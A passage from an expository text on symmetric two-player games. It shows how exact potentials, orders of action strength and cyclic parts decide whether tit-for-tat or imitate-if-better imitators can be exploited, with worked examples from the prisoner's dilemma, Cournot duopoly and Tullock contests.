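is an exact potential. It is symmetric, because p(x, y) + f(y) = p(y, x) + f(x) is just the assumption about the gaps with its terms rearranged. When the row player switches, f(y) stays the same, so P changes by exactly the row player's gain. By symmetry the same holds for the column player. A symmetric two-player game therefore has strengths if and only if it has an exact potential.

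With strengths of 0 for cooperation and 5 for defection, the formula gives the prisoner's dilemma a potential of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 6 for mutual defection. These equal Rosenthal's sums for the game.

To find the strengths, we only need one column of the table of gaps. Pick any reference action r, give it strength 0, and let f(x) = D(x, r). If the game has a potential, every other gap must then satisfy

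D(x, y) = D(x, r) − D(y, r).

In a game with ten actions, nine of the 45 gaps between different actions determine the strengths, and the other 36 are the conditions counted earlier. In rock-paper-scissors with rock as the reference, paper gets a strength of 2 and scissors a strength of −2. By these strengths, paper should lead scissors by 4, but it trails by 2.

It doesn't matter which reference action we choose. In a potential game, any two columns of the gap table differ only by a constant, so the action with the largest lead against one opposing action also has the largest lead against every other opposing action.

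### Equivalent conditions

Duersch and colleagues collect five conditions on a symmetric two-player game and show, partly from earlier results, that they are equivalent:

- The game has an exact potential.
- Its gap game, in which each player's payoff is the payoff gap, has an exact potential.
- The gap is additively separable, meaning that D(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) for some functions f and g.
- The gap has increasing differences.
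- The gap has decreasing differences.

Additive separability means that the gap has the form f(x) + g(y). The gap is zero when both players choose the same action, so f(x) + g(x) = 0 and g = −f. The gap game therefore has the potential f(x) + f(y). A player who cares only about the gap should choose the strongest action whatever the opponent does, so that action is dominant in the gap game even if it is a poor choice in the original game.

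A finite potential game always has a strongest action, but an infinite one may not. In Voorneveld's game of naming whole numbers, action x has strength 2x, so there is always a stronger action. An infinite game does have a strongest action if payoffs are continuous and the set of actions is compact, which for numbers means closed and bounded.

The last two conditions in the list need an ordering of the actions, such as from low to high effort. The gap has increasing differences if switching to a higher action improves a player's relative position at least as much against a higher opposing action as against a lower one. It has decreasing differences if the improvement is at least as large against the lower action. Ordinary payoffs rarely have both properties. Economists call actions strategic complements if more by one player makes the other's more worthwhile, as with effort when two people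 are looking for each other to trade, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other's less worthwhile, as with output when two firms sell the same good.

For payoff gaps, however, either property implies the other. Take x′ higher than x, and y′ higher than y. Increasing differences mean that

D(x′, y′) − D(x, y′) ≥ D(x′, y) − D(x, y).

Swapping the two actions in a gap reverses its sign. If we do this in all four places and rearrange, we get

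D(y′, x) − D(y, x) ≥ D(y′, x′) − D(y, x′).

So the improvement from switching from y to y′ is at least as large against the lower action x as against the higher action x′, which is the condition for decreasing differences. Since both inequalities hold for all actions, neither is ever strict, and the improvement from a switch is the same against every opposing action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it was 5 both times. *Pure Strategy Equilibria* describes the equivalence as surprising.

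There is also a condition on the payoffs themselves that is often easier to spot. Duersch and colleagues show that a game qualifies if its payoff has the form

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + a(x, y), where a(x, y) = a(y, x).

Here u(x) is what an action brings its own player, v(y) is what the opponent's action brings the player, and a(x, y) is what both players receive equally. The shared part cancels in the gap between the two players' payoffs, so the strength of x is u(x) − v(x), what the action brings its own player minus what it brings the opponent. The form is stated as a sufficient condition, but every symmetric two-player potential game has it, because the payoff P(x, y) + h(y) has this form with u equal to zero.

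Several of their examples fit the form directly. In the table, c(x) is the cost of action x, g is a benefit that both players receive equally, and the other letters are constants.

| Game | Payoff to x against y | Strength of x |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | g(x, y) − c(x) | −c(x) |
| Working at the pace of the slower partner | min(x, y) − c(x) | −c(x) |
| Searching for a trading partner | αxy − c(x) | −c(x) |
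| Putting effort into a relationship | x(k + y − x) | kx − x² |

In the first three games, both players receive the same benefit, so the player with the lower cost earns more by the difference in cost. The lowest-cost action is therefore the strongest, even where both players would be better off with a higher-cost one. Suppose two partners each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and each unit of effort costs 0.25. If both choose 7, they earn 5.25 each, which is an equilibrium and maximizes the potential. But 7 is the weakest action. A player who chooses 1 against it earns 0.75 while the partner loses 0.75, and the gap of 1.5 equals the cost of six units of effort.

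Every symmetric game with two actions has a potential, as the four-step test showed, because there is no third action whose gaps could conflict with the only lead. Matching pennies has two actions and no potential, but it isn't symmetric, because one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't.

### Ueda's coefficients

Ueda proves the same equivalence with a different sign and scale. He works with half the payoff gap and writes it as

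½D(x, y) = c(y) − c(x),

where the numbers c are coefficients that later appear in his formula for a zero-determinant strategy. Comparing this with D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) gives c = −f/2, up to a constant. A strong action therefore has a low coefficient.

His zero-sum game with three actions, whose order is 2, 3, 1, shows how the two scales match up.

| Action | Gap over action 1 | Ueda's c | Strength, −2c |
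|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

Each strength in the last column is the gap over action 1, minus 1. Ueda also gives the game's potential, set to 0 when both players play action 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each entry of the potential is half the sum of the two actions' strengths, plus 1. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a player's payoff is half the difference between those strengths, so the potential depends only on the strengths. This is why action 2 is the strongest action, is dominant, and gives the highest potential when both players choose it. In games with some common interest, these three properties may not belong to the same action.

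Ueda makes a slip in his proof when he derives a potential from the coefficients. He subtracts c(y) from the payoff, but the correct term is 2c(y), because c accounts for only half the gap between the two players' payoffs. Action 1 earns −2 against action 2, and action 2 earns 2 against action 1. A symmetric potential must have the same value in both cases. Subtracting c(y) gives −0.5 and 1.5, while subtracting 2c(y) gives 1 for both. The theorem still holds, and the potential in the table is correct.

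### Two firms choosing quantities

In a Cournot duopoly, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, two firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the margin, meaning the price minus the cost of producing one unit, is 12 − x − y. A firm that produces x earns p(x, y) = x(12 − x − y). Both firms sell at the same margin, so the payoff gap is

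D(x, y) = (x − y)(12 − x − y) = (12x − x²) − (12y − y²),

and the strength of a quantity is f(x) = 12x − x². This is highest at 6. If both firms produce 6, the margin is zero, as it would be in a perfectly competitive market.

The firm that sells more earns more when the margin is positive and loses more when it is negative, so the quantity closer to 6 is always the stronger one. Quantities of 5 and 7 are equally strong, because if one firm sells 5 and the other sells 7, the margin is zero and neither earns anything.

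Adding f(y) to the payoff gives the potential,

P(x, y) = 12(x + y) − x² − y² − xy,

which agrees with the formula in Yildiz's slides for any number of firms. A small increase in x changes it at a rate of 12 − 2x − y, and a small increase in y at a rate of 12 − 2y − x. Both rates are zero when each firm produces 4, which is the Nash equilibrium and the highest point of the potential.

| Quantity produced by each firm | Strength | Profit of each firm | Potential |
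|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Strength is highest at 6, joint profit at 3 and the potential at 4. In every row, the potential is the sum of the strength and the profit. The reason is that the potential equals both p(x, y) + f(y) and p(y, x) + f(x). Taking the average of these two expressions gives

P(x, y) = the players' average payoff + the average strength of their actions.

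This holds in every symmetric two-player potential game. It explains why the equilibrium quantity of 4 lies between the quantity that is best for both firms together and the one that is best for getting ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has the highest potential because it adds 5 in strength and loses only 2 in payoff compared with mutual cooperation. In the game with actions A and B, choosing the stronger action together adds only 1 in strength and loses 4 in payoff, so the potential is higher when both players choose the weaker action.

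If one firm raises its quantity from 4 to 6 while the other stays at 4, its own profit falls from 16 to 12 and the other's falls from 16 to 8. The strength of its quantity rises by 4, the difference between the two losses. For a small enough move, the firm's own loss is tiny compared with the other's, because its profit curve is flat at its equilibrium quantity. So near a symmetric equilibrium like this one, strength rises in whichever direction hurts the opponent.

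When firms compete on price, that direction is down. Duersch and colleagues include an example in which two firms sell similar but not identical products, and a firm that raises its price loses customers to its rival. There are no production costs, and a firm that charges x when its rival charges y earns x(12 + y/4 − x/2), so the strength of a price x is 12x − x²/2. The strongest price is 12, the equilibrium price is 16, and the firms would earn the most together at 24. A firm that charges 12 against 16 earns 120 while its rival earns 112, but it could earn 128 by also charging 16.

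The quantity game allows any production cost that depends only on a firm's own output, because that cost is subtracted from the strength. But demand must be linear. If the margin is a curved function m(x + y), the gap is (x − y)m(x + y), so how much a firm gains on its rival by producing more depends on the rival's output. With a constant unit cost, the firm that sells more still earns more whenever the margin is positive, so the quantities may have an order even though they have no strengths.

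In Ueda's Cournot example, the coefficient is c(x) = f(x), which has the opposite sign and twice the size of the one in his general result. This is because he matches the coefficients in the example to the opponent's payoff minus the player's own, rather than to half the amount by which the player's payoff exceeds the opponent's. The strengths do not depend on this choice.

### One potential, many orders

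If a game has a potential, its actions have strengths, but the values of the potential do not determine them. For any symmetric function P and any strengths f, the payoff p(x, y) = P(x, y) − f(y) gives a game with that potential and those strengths. For example, adding a bonus to each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the opponent defects lowers the strength of defection but leaves the potential unchanged.

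| | No bonus | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate against a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate against a defector | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect against a defector | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Strength of defection minus strength of cooperation | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The bonus doesn't depend on a player's own action, so all three games have the same incentives, equilibrium and potential. But defection is stronger in the first game, neither action is stronger in the second, and cooperation is stronger in the third.

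With the bonus of 5, the dilemma becomes a game of identical interest, in which both players always receive the same payoff. All actions are equally strong in such a game because every gap is zero. Conversely, if all actions in a symmetric two-player game are equally strong, the players always receive the same payoff. This shared payoff is an exact potential, and it can still be higher for some outcomes than for others. In this game, both players earn 6 if they both defect and 3 if they both cooperate.

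## Which games have an order of strength but no potential?

An exact potential always puts a game's actions in order, but some games have an order without a potential. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
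| C | 0, −1 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |

The payoff gaps are D(A, B) = 1, D(C, A) = 1 and D(C, B) = 10, so the order from strongest to weakest is C, A, B. If these gaps were differences between numerical strengths, D(C, B) would equal D(C, A) + D(A, B), which is 2. It is 10, so the game has no exact potential.

### Games without cycles

A generalized rock-paper-scissors game is a symmetric game with a set of actions in which every action loses to another action in the set. The set doesn't have to include all the game's actions. In an example from *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, a fourth action beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 1. The fourth action is the strongest, but the other three still can't be put in order.

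A game has no such set exactly when it has no cycle, meaning a loop of actions in which each one beats the next. Any cycle is itself such a set, because each action in it loses to the one before. Conversely, suppose every action in a set loses to another action in the set. Starting from any action, we can move to one in the set that beats it, then to one that beats that action, and so on. Because the set is finite, this path must eventually return to an action it has already visited, which completes a cycle. Duersch and colleagues use this equivalence to show which games let an opponent exploit imitate-if-better without limit.

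If a game has no cycles, every set of its actions includes at least one that loses to no other action in the set. One of the remaining actions can therefore always go next on Ueda's top-down list. In the example, C goes first. A then goes ahead of B, because C is no longer there to beat A. The last action on the list is a weakest one, because every earlier action was chosen while the last was still available and so doesn't lose to it.

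The procedure also tests whether an order exists. If it reaches a set in which every action loses to another in the set, it has found a rock-paper-scissors set. Removing actions can't make the procedure miss a cycle, because an action that loses to none of those remaining can't be in a cycle with them. For a game with ten actions, the procedure needs at most nine choices, instead of a check of all 968 sets of three or more actions.

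### Ties

Ties can make the order less informative than a list suggests. Duersch and colleagues describe the gaps in a coordination game in which players can also stay out. Action B beats action A by 3, and staying out ties with both. Because the gaps require only that B come before A, Ueda's procedure can produce three lists: B, A, out; B, out, A; and out, B, A.

A list can be unique and still not show that two actions tie. In another of Duersch and colleagues' examples, action b beats c by 1, c beats a by 1, and a ties with b. The only possible list is b, c, a, which puts b ahead of a even though they tie. We can't give a and b the same number to show the tie, because c's number would have to be lower than b's and higher than a's.

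Ties like these also arise in bargaining. In a simple version of the Nash demand game, two people each demand a share of 10, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. A demand of 6 beats a demand of 4, because both can be met and 6 is more. But a demand of 7 ties with both, because adding it to either gives more than 10. A demand of 10 ties with every other demand, so it can go anywhere on the list.

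### Separating the additive part from the cyclic part

We can measure how far a game is from having strengths by finding the numbers that best fit its gaps. These are each action's average gap against all actions, including itself.

| | Gap against A | Gap against B | Gap against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −10 | −11/3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11/3 |

In a potential game, these averages would be strengths, because averaging f(x) − f(y) over all y gives f(x) minus a constant. In this game, the difference between two actions' averages never equals the gap between those actions.

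| Comparison | Gap | Difference between averages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 11/3 | −8/3 |
| C over A | 1 | 11/3 | −8/3 |
| C over B | 10 | 22/3 | 8/3 |

The remainders form rock-paper-scissors, in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 8/3. With three actions, the remainders always have this form, because each action's remainders add up to zero, so whatever it gains against one opponent it loses against the other. The margin is the sum of the gaps around the cycle divided by three, here (−1 − 1 + 10)/3 = 8/3.

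The averages make the sum of squared remainders as small as possible. The squares of the three gaps add up to 102. The cyclic part accounts for about 21% of that total and the additive part for the rest.

This is a special case of the split into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts that Candogan and colleagues found for all finite games. The harmonic part of the original game is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 4/3 for a win and −4/3 for a loss, so each winning gap is 8/3. Removing this part changes each payoff by at most 4/3 and leaves a potential game in which A, B and C have strengths 0, −11/3 and 11/3.

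If we split the gap game instead, the term f(x) in its additive part f(x) − f(y) goes into the potential part, because players can change it by changing their own action. The term −f(y) goes into the nonstrategic part, because only the opponent can change it.

Candogan and colleagues analyze three-action zero-sum games of this kind and call them "generalized rock-paper-scissors", a term Duersch and colleagues use differently. Candogan and colleagues allow any three gaps, positive or negative, so their definition covers the gaps between A, B and C even though these have no cycle.

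Sandholm's test with averages detects the same cyclic part. The test produces a table of remainders for each player. In a symmetric game, the difference between any entry in one player's table and its mirror image is the cyclic part of the gap between the two actions, so the table is symmetric exactly when there is no cyclic part.

### How large a cyclic part an order can survive

A game has an exact potential only if its cyclic part is zero, but it can have an order of strength even if its cyclic part is large. The three games below each have three actions, called top, middle and bottom according to their place in the order. The averages are in the same sequence.

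| Top over middle | Middle over bottom | Top over bottom | Averages | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11/3, 0, −11/3 | 8/3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 11/3, 0, −11/3 | 19/3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2/3, 3, −11/3 | 10/3 |

In the game with actions C, A and B, where the gaps are 1, 1 and 10, the cyclic part opposes the order in both comparisons between neighbours, whose averages differ by only 11/3. A cyclic part larger than 11/3 would reverse both results and create a cycle.

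In the game with gaps 10, 10 and 1, the averages are unchanged but the cyclic part runs in the opposite direction. It opposes the order only between the top and bottom actions. Their averages differ by 22/3, which is more than the cyclic part of 19/3, so the order holds. Whether a game has an order therefore depends on both the direction and the size of its cyclic part.

When there is no potential, we shouldn't treat the averages as strengths, because they can rank the actions in the wrong order. In the game with gaps 1, 10 and 1, top beats both other actions by 1, but middle has a higher average because it beats bottom by 10.

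### Single-peaked gaps

Duersch and colleagues give several conditions that guarantee an order, so we may not have to search for cycles directly. One is that the gaps are quasiconcave, or single-peaked. This means we can arrange the actions in a line so that, as we move along it, the gap against any given opposing action never rises again once it has fallen.

To see why this rules out cycles, suppose every action in some set loses to another action in the set. No action can lose to actions on both sides of it, because its gap of zero against itself would be a dip between two positive gaps. The leftmost action must lose to one on its right, and the rightmost to one on its left. So there must be two neighbours in the set, x and y, with x on the left, such that x loses to some action z on its right and y loses to some action w on its left.

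The gap against w is zero at w and negative at y, so it must also be negative at z, which is at least as far along the line as y. The gap against z is zero at z and negative at x, so moving left, it must also be negative at w. But w and z can't both lose to each other, so there is no such set.

If actions are numbers, gaps are single-peaked whenever a player's payoff is concave in their own action and convex in the opponent's. The gap is then concave in the player's action, because a concave function minus a convex one is concave. The demand game also has single-peaked gaps. Against a demand of 3, for example, the gap rises until the other player demands 7, then drops to zero because the two demands exceed the amount available.

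Single-peaked gaps need not add up. Duersch and colleagues mention a game in which players choose numbers from 1 to 2 and each earns their own number divided by the opponent's. The higher number is always stronger. A player who chooses 2 earns 1.5 more than an opponent who chooses 1, but the gaps between 2 and 1.5 and between 1.5 and 1 add up to only about 1.42. Conversely, strengths always imply single-peaked gaps, since we can order the actions by strength.

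With three actions, a game has an order exactly when its gaps are single-peaked. If there is an order, we can put an action that loses to nothing in the middle of the line, where it can't cause a dip. With four actions, a game can have an order without having single-peaked gaps. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and every lead is 1, except that action 1 leads 2 by 5 and action 2 leads 3 by 5. Of actions 2, 3 and 4, action 2 does the worst of the three against action 1, action 3 does the worst against action 2, and action 4 does the worst against action 3. So whichever of the three is between the other two on the line causes a dip.

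### Contests and competing firms

In the rent-seeking contest that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, two people bid for a prize. Each pays their own bid, and their chance of winning is their share of the total bids. If the prize is worth 12, someone who bids x against y earns 12x/(x + y) − x on average. The payoff gap is

D(x, y) = (x − y)(12 − x − y)/(x + y) = [(12x − x²) − (12y − y²)]/(x + y).

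The expression in square brackets is the gap from the earlier example of two firms choosing quantities. Dividing it by the total bids keeps its sign, so the bids have the same order as the quantities, and the bid closer to 6 is always stronger. But the division changes the sizes of the gaps.

| Comparison | Gap between quantities | Gap between bids |
|---|---|---|
| 6 over 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 over 2 | 12 | 2 |
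| 6 over 2 | 16 | 2 |

The gaps between quantities add up, since 4 + 12 = 16, but the gaps between bids don't, so the contest has an order of strength but no exact potential. The strongest bid is 6, and if both people bid 6, together they spend the full value of the prize. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids only 3.

Quantities also have an order of strength when demand is curved, provided both firms have the same constant unit cost and the profit margin falls as total output rises. The stronger of two quantities is the one closer to half the output at which the margin reaches zero. The shape of the demand curve affects only the sizes of the gaps.

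Duersch and colleagues cover both examples with a result on aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and an aggregate of both actions, such as total output. The result requires finitely many actions, at least one of which loses to no other. For a given aggregate, the payoff must be single-peaked in the player's own action. If a higher action gives a higher payoff than a lower one when the aggregate is large, it must also do so when the aggregate is small. A game that meets these conditions has no cycles. The result covers firms with any decreasing demand and any increasing costs, if the other conditions hold.

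They also prove a companion result for games in which, at a given total, intermediate actions do worse than at least one of the extremes. It requires the opposite relation between totals: if a higher action gives a higher payoff than a lower one at a small total, it must also do so at a large total. In such a game, any action that loses to no other must be the highest or the lowest.

### Which kind of potential gives which kind of order

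Another sufficient condition is that the gap game has a generalized ordinal potential. Suppose that x is stronger than y and both players are playing y. If one player switches to x, they take the lead, and if the other then switches to x, they make up the difference. Each switch raises the potential, so it is higher when both play x than when both play y. There can be no cycle, because the potential would have to rise at every step around it and still return to its starting value.

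An ordinal potential also accounts for ties. When x and y tie, neither of the two switches changes the switching player's payoff, so the potential has the same value when both players play x as when both play y. Ties therefore can't conflict with the order as they did in the examples above.

| Potential of the gap game | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Exact | strengths, whose differences equal the gaps |
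| Weighted | strengths as well |
| Ordinal | a ranking in which tied actions share a place |
| Generalized ordinal | at least one list, but tied actions may not share a place |

The gap game has the exact potential f(x) + f(y), up to a constant, so when both players play x, the potential is twice the strength of x. For symmetric games, requiring only a weighted potential is not a weaker condition, because Duersch and colleagues use the same weight for both players, and multiplying the potential by that weight makes it exact.

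The gap game for actions A, B and C has an ordinal potential but no exact one. Against every opposing action, C does best and B does worst, so if we assign 2 to C, 1 to A and 0 to B, the sum of the two players' numbers is an ordinal potential. The gap game for the coordination game with the option of staying out has only a generalized ordinal potential, because staying out ties with two actions that don't tie with each other.

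A game can have an order even if its gap game has no potential of any of these kinds. In the game with gaps 10, 10 and 1, suppose one player plays top and the other plays middle.

1. The player who is behind by 10 switches to bottom and is now behind by only 1.
2. The leader switches from top to middle and increases the lead to 10.
3. The player who is behind switches to middle and draws level.
4. The other player switches back to top and leads by 10 again.

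The order top, middle, bottom has no cycles or ties, but players who care only about the gap can still return to where they started through switches that each benefit the player making them.

All these results concern potentials of the gap game. For exact potentials this makes no difference, because a symmetric game has one exactly when its gap game does. For ordinal potentials it matters a great deal. The original game with actions A, B and C has an ordinal potential of its own:

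| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Now suppose players receive a bonus of 4 whenever the opponent plays A and a bonus of 8 whenever the opponent plays C. As with the bonus in the prisoner's dilemma, the incentives and the ordinal potential stay the same. But B now beats A by 3, A beats C by 3 and C beats B by 2, so the game no longer has an order of strength.

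The same thing can happen in any finite symmetric two-player game without an exact potential. If players receive a bonus equal to the average gap of the opponent's action, the additive part of the gaps disappears and only the cyclic part remains. Since each action's remaining gaps add up to zero, an action that beats another must also lose to some other action, so there must be a cycle. In a game with an exact potential, such a bonus can change which action is strongest, but it can't destroy the order.

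## When can an imitator not be beaten?

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper proved that if the actions of a finite game have an order of strength, a player who copies only winning actions (imitate-if-better) can fall only a limited amount behind. They showed that if the game also has an exact potential, even a player who copies every action (tit-for-tat) never falls behind in total by more than the largest payoff gap possible in one round. They also proved that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over imitate-if-better in every finite game without such an order, and over tit-for-tat in every game without an exact potential.

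### The toughest opponent

Duersch and colleagues cover every possible opponent by considering the most dangerous one, who knows the imitator's rule and first action, never makes a mistake, can commit to a plan of any length, and cares only about the sum of the payoff gaps. If even this opponent can't get far ahead, an opponent who is less informed, less patient or more interested in their own payoff can't either.

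Tit-for-tat and imitate-if-better leave nothing to chance, so an opponent who knows the rule and the first action can work out every later move in advance. A plan against them is therefore just a list of actions, and a bound that holds for every list holds for every opponent. The results distinguish three levels of protection:

- A rule is essentially unbeatable if, whatever its first action, the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest one-round gap.
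- A rule has a bounded loss if the lead can never exceed some fixed number, which may be larger than that gap.
- A rule is subject to a money pump if, from some first action, the opponent can make the lead as large as they like.

No rule that allows any first action can guarantee more than essential unbeatability, because the imitator might open with the action that can lose by the most, and the opponent might play the action that inflicts that loss.

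If the total amount a rule can lose by is bounded, the rule is unbeatable in the long run, because the opponent's average lead per round shrinks to zero as the game continues. Ueda uses "unbeatable" for what Duersch and colleagues call "essentially unbeatable", and "weakly unbeatable" for a player whose long-run average payoff is at least the opponent's.

### Why strengths protect an imitator

Suppose a game has an exact potential, so that D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y). Let xₜ be the opponent's action in round t and yₜ the imitator's. The opponent's total lead after T rounds is the sum of f(xₜ) − f(yₜ), which we can regroup as

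f(x_T) − f(y₁) + [f(x₁) − f(y₂)] + [f(x₂) − f(y₃)] + … + [f(x_{T−1}) − f(y_T)].

Each bracket compares the opponent's action in one round with the imitator's action in the next. For tit-for-tat these are the same action, so every bracket is zero and the total lead is

f(x_T) − f(y₁) = D(x_T, y₁).

The terms in between therefore cancel, and the opponent's lead over tit-for-tat depends only on tit-for-tat's first action and the opponent's latest one. This lead, D(x_T, y₁), is itself a possible one-round gap, so tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable.

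Under imitate-if-better, a bracket is zero if the imitator has just copied the opponent. If the imitator has kept its own action, the opponent's last action was no stronger than the imitator's, so the bracket is zero or negative. The total lead is therefore at most D(x_T, y₁), and this rule is essentially unbeatable too.

The earlier game, in which two firms choose quantities, shows both cases. Quantities of 3, 4, 5 and 6 have strengths of 27, 32, 35 and 36. Suppose the imitating firm starts at 3 and its rival produces 5, 4, 6 and 3 in turn.

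| Round | Rival | Tit-for-tat | Rival's total lead | Imitate-if-better | Rival's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

In every round, the rival's lead over tit-for-tat is the strength of the rival's current quantity minus 27. Imitate-if-better does at least as well as tit-for-tat throughout and finishes ahead.

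Tit-for-tat cannot build up a lead either, because D(x_T, y₁) is bounded below as well as above. Ueda notes that tit-for-tat can never win, which is the starting point for treating it as a way to control payoffs. Imitate-if-better can win in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, where it gains 5 in every round if it starts by defecting against an opponent who always cooperates.

The proof requires a largest one-round gap, which exists if the game is finite, or if payoffs are continuous and the set of actions is compact. Voorneveld's game of naming whole numbers has an exact potential but no largest gap. An opponent who names one more than the imitator's number in every round gains 2 each time.

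### Other rules that the proof covers

The argument about the brackets assumes only that the imitator always copies an opponent who has just earned more, and otherwise either copies or stays put. Duersch and colleagues therefore prove the result for every rule with these two properties. The choice between copying and staying put may depend on chance or on the whole history of play.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this class includes some rules that hardly look like imitation, such as always defecting, grim trigger (which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever), and two-tits-for-tat (which defects twice after each defection by the opponent).

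Tit-for-two-tats is outside the class because it defects only after two defections in a row. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating never makes it defect, and extends their lead by 5 points every two rounds. Pavlov is also outside the class. It repeats an action that earned 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1, so after mutual defection it switches to cooperation, which neither player has just used. Against an opponent who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and falls 5 points further behind each time.

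Every symmetric two-action game has a potential, so every rule in the class is essentially unbeatable in all of them. In chicken, for example, no opponent can lead by more than 3.

### Why tit-for-tat needs a potential

The converse says that tit-for-tat fails in every game without an exact potential. Duersch and colleagues prove this with sequences of just three actions.

Take any three actions a, b and c. Let tit-for-tat open with c while the opponent repeats a, b, c. In each cycle the opponent plays a against c, b against a and c against b, and gains

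S = D(a, c) + D(b, a) + D(c, b).

If S is positive, the opponent can build an unlimited lead by repeating the cycle. If S is negative, the opponent can instead repeat the cycle in reverse, playing c, b, a against a tit-for-tat player who opens with a. The players then play the same three pairs of actions with the roles reversed, so each gap changes sign and the opponent gains −S per cycle.

Tit-for-tat is therefore safe from both sequences only if S is zero. In that case

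D(a, b) = D(a, c) − D(b, c).

If this holds for every three actions, we can fix a reference action c and define the strength of each action x as f(x) = D(x, c). We saw earlier that a symmetric two-player game with strengths has an exact potential. So tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable exactly when the game has an exact potential.

In a finite game, either an opponent's lead over tit-for-tat never exceeds the largest payoff gap possible in a single round, or some cycle of three actions is a money pump, which the opponent can repeat to extend its lead indefinitely. The lead may grow slowly. Suppose players choose numbers from 1 to 2 and each earns their own number divided by the other's. An opponent who repeats 2, 1.5, 1 gains 1.5 on tit-for-tat by jumping from 1 to 2 and loses about 1.42 over the two steps back down, so its lead grows by about 0.08 every three rounds.

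The game with actions A, B and C from the previous section has the order C, A, B but no potential. Its gaps are D(C, B) = 10, D(C, A) = 1 and D(A, B) = 1. Suppose both kinds of imitator open with B and the opponent repeats C, A, B.

| Round | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's total lead | Imitate-if-better | Opponent's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | 10 | B | 10 |
| 2 | A | C | 9 | C | 9 |
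| 3 | B | A | 8 | C | −1 |
| 4 | C | B | 18 | C | −1 |
| 5 | A | C | 17 | C | −2 |
| 6 | B | A | 16 | C | −12 |

The opponent gains 8 every three rounds against a tit-for-tat player, taking two losses of 1 to lead that player from C back to B, where the opponent can win 10 again. An imitate-if-better player never leaves C. Whatever action that player opens with, the opponent's lead never exceeds 10, so imitate-if-better is essentially unbeatable here even though the game has no potential.

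A gain of 8 every three rounds is 8/3 per round, which is the size of the game's cyclic part. No plan has a better long-run average. Each gap is the sum of an additive part and a cyclic part. The additive parts cancel from round to round, just as strengths do, and the cyclic parts add at most 8/3 in any round. In every three-action game, the size of the cyclic part is the most that a tit-for-tat player can lose per round in the long run.

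### When copying only winners fails

The theorem for imitate-if-better is about order rather than strengths. In a finite symmetric two-player game, this rule is subject to a money pump if and only if the game is a generalized rock-paper-scissors game.

Duersch and colleagues first note that an opponent of imitate-if-better never has a reason to accept a loss. When the opponent plays a losing action, the imitator keeps its current action. The opponent could have achieved the same result without the loss by matching the imitator's action. Giving up a little now to win more later, which worked against tit-for-tat, therefore doesn't help against imitate-if-better.

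One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose there is a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set, and the imitator opens with an action from it. The opponent can play the action in the set that beats it. The imitator then copies that action, which also loses to another in the set, so the opponent can win again. Every win adds at least the smallest winning gap in the set to the opponent's lead, so the lead grows without limit.

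The opponent's actions eventually repeat, forming a loop in which the opponent wins every round and the imitator copies every time. Duersch and colleagues call this an imitation cycle. The simplest case is the earlier sequence of paper, scissors, rock.

Conversely, suppose the game has no such set. We can then list its actions in order of strength, with each action above those it beats. The imitator moves up the list each time the opponent wins a round, and never moves down. With n actions, the imitator can move up at most n − 1 times, so the opponent can win at most n − 1 rounds. The opponent's total lead is therefore at most n − 1 times the largest one-round gap.

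An imitator can be beaten even in a game with a strongest action. In the earlier example where a fourth action beats rock, paper and scissors, an imitator who opens with the fourth action is safe, but one who opens with rock can lose forever, because the opponent has no reason to play the fourth action and let the imitator copy it. But a finite game always has a money pump if no action is safe against all others, since the whole set of actions is then a rock-paper-scissors set.

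The theorem also assumes that the payoffs stay the same in every round. Tsakas (2014) shows in *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs* that the imitator's protection can fail when the payoffs are randomly disturbed.

### A limited loss can still be large

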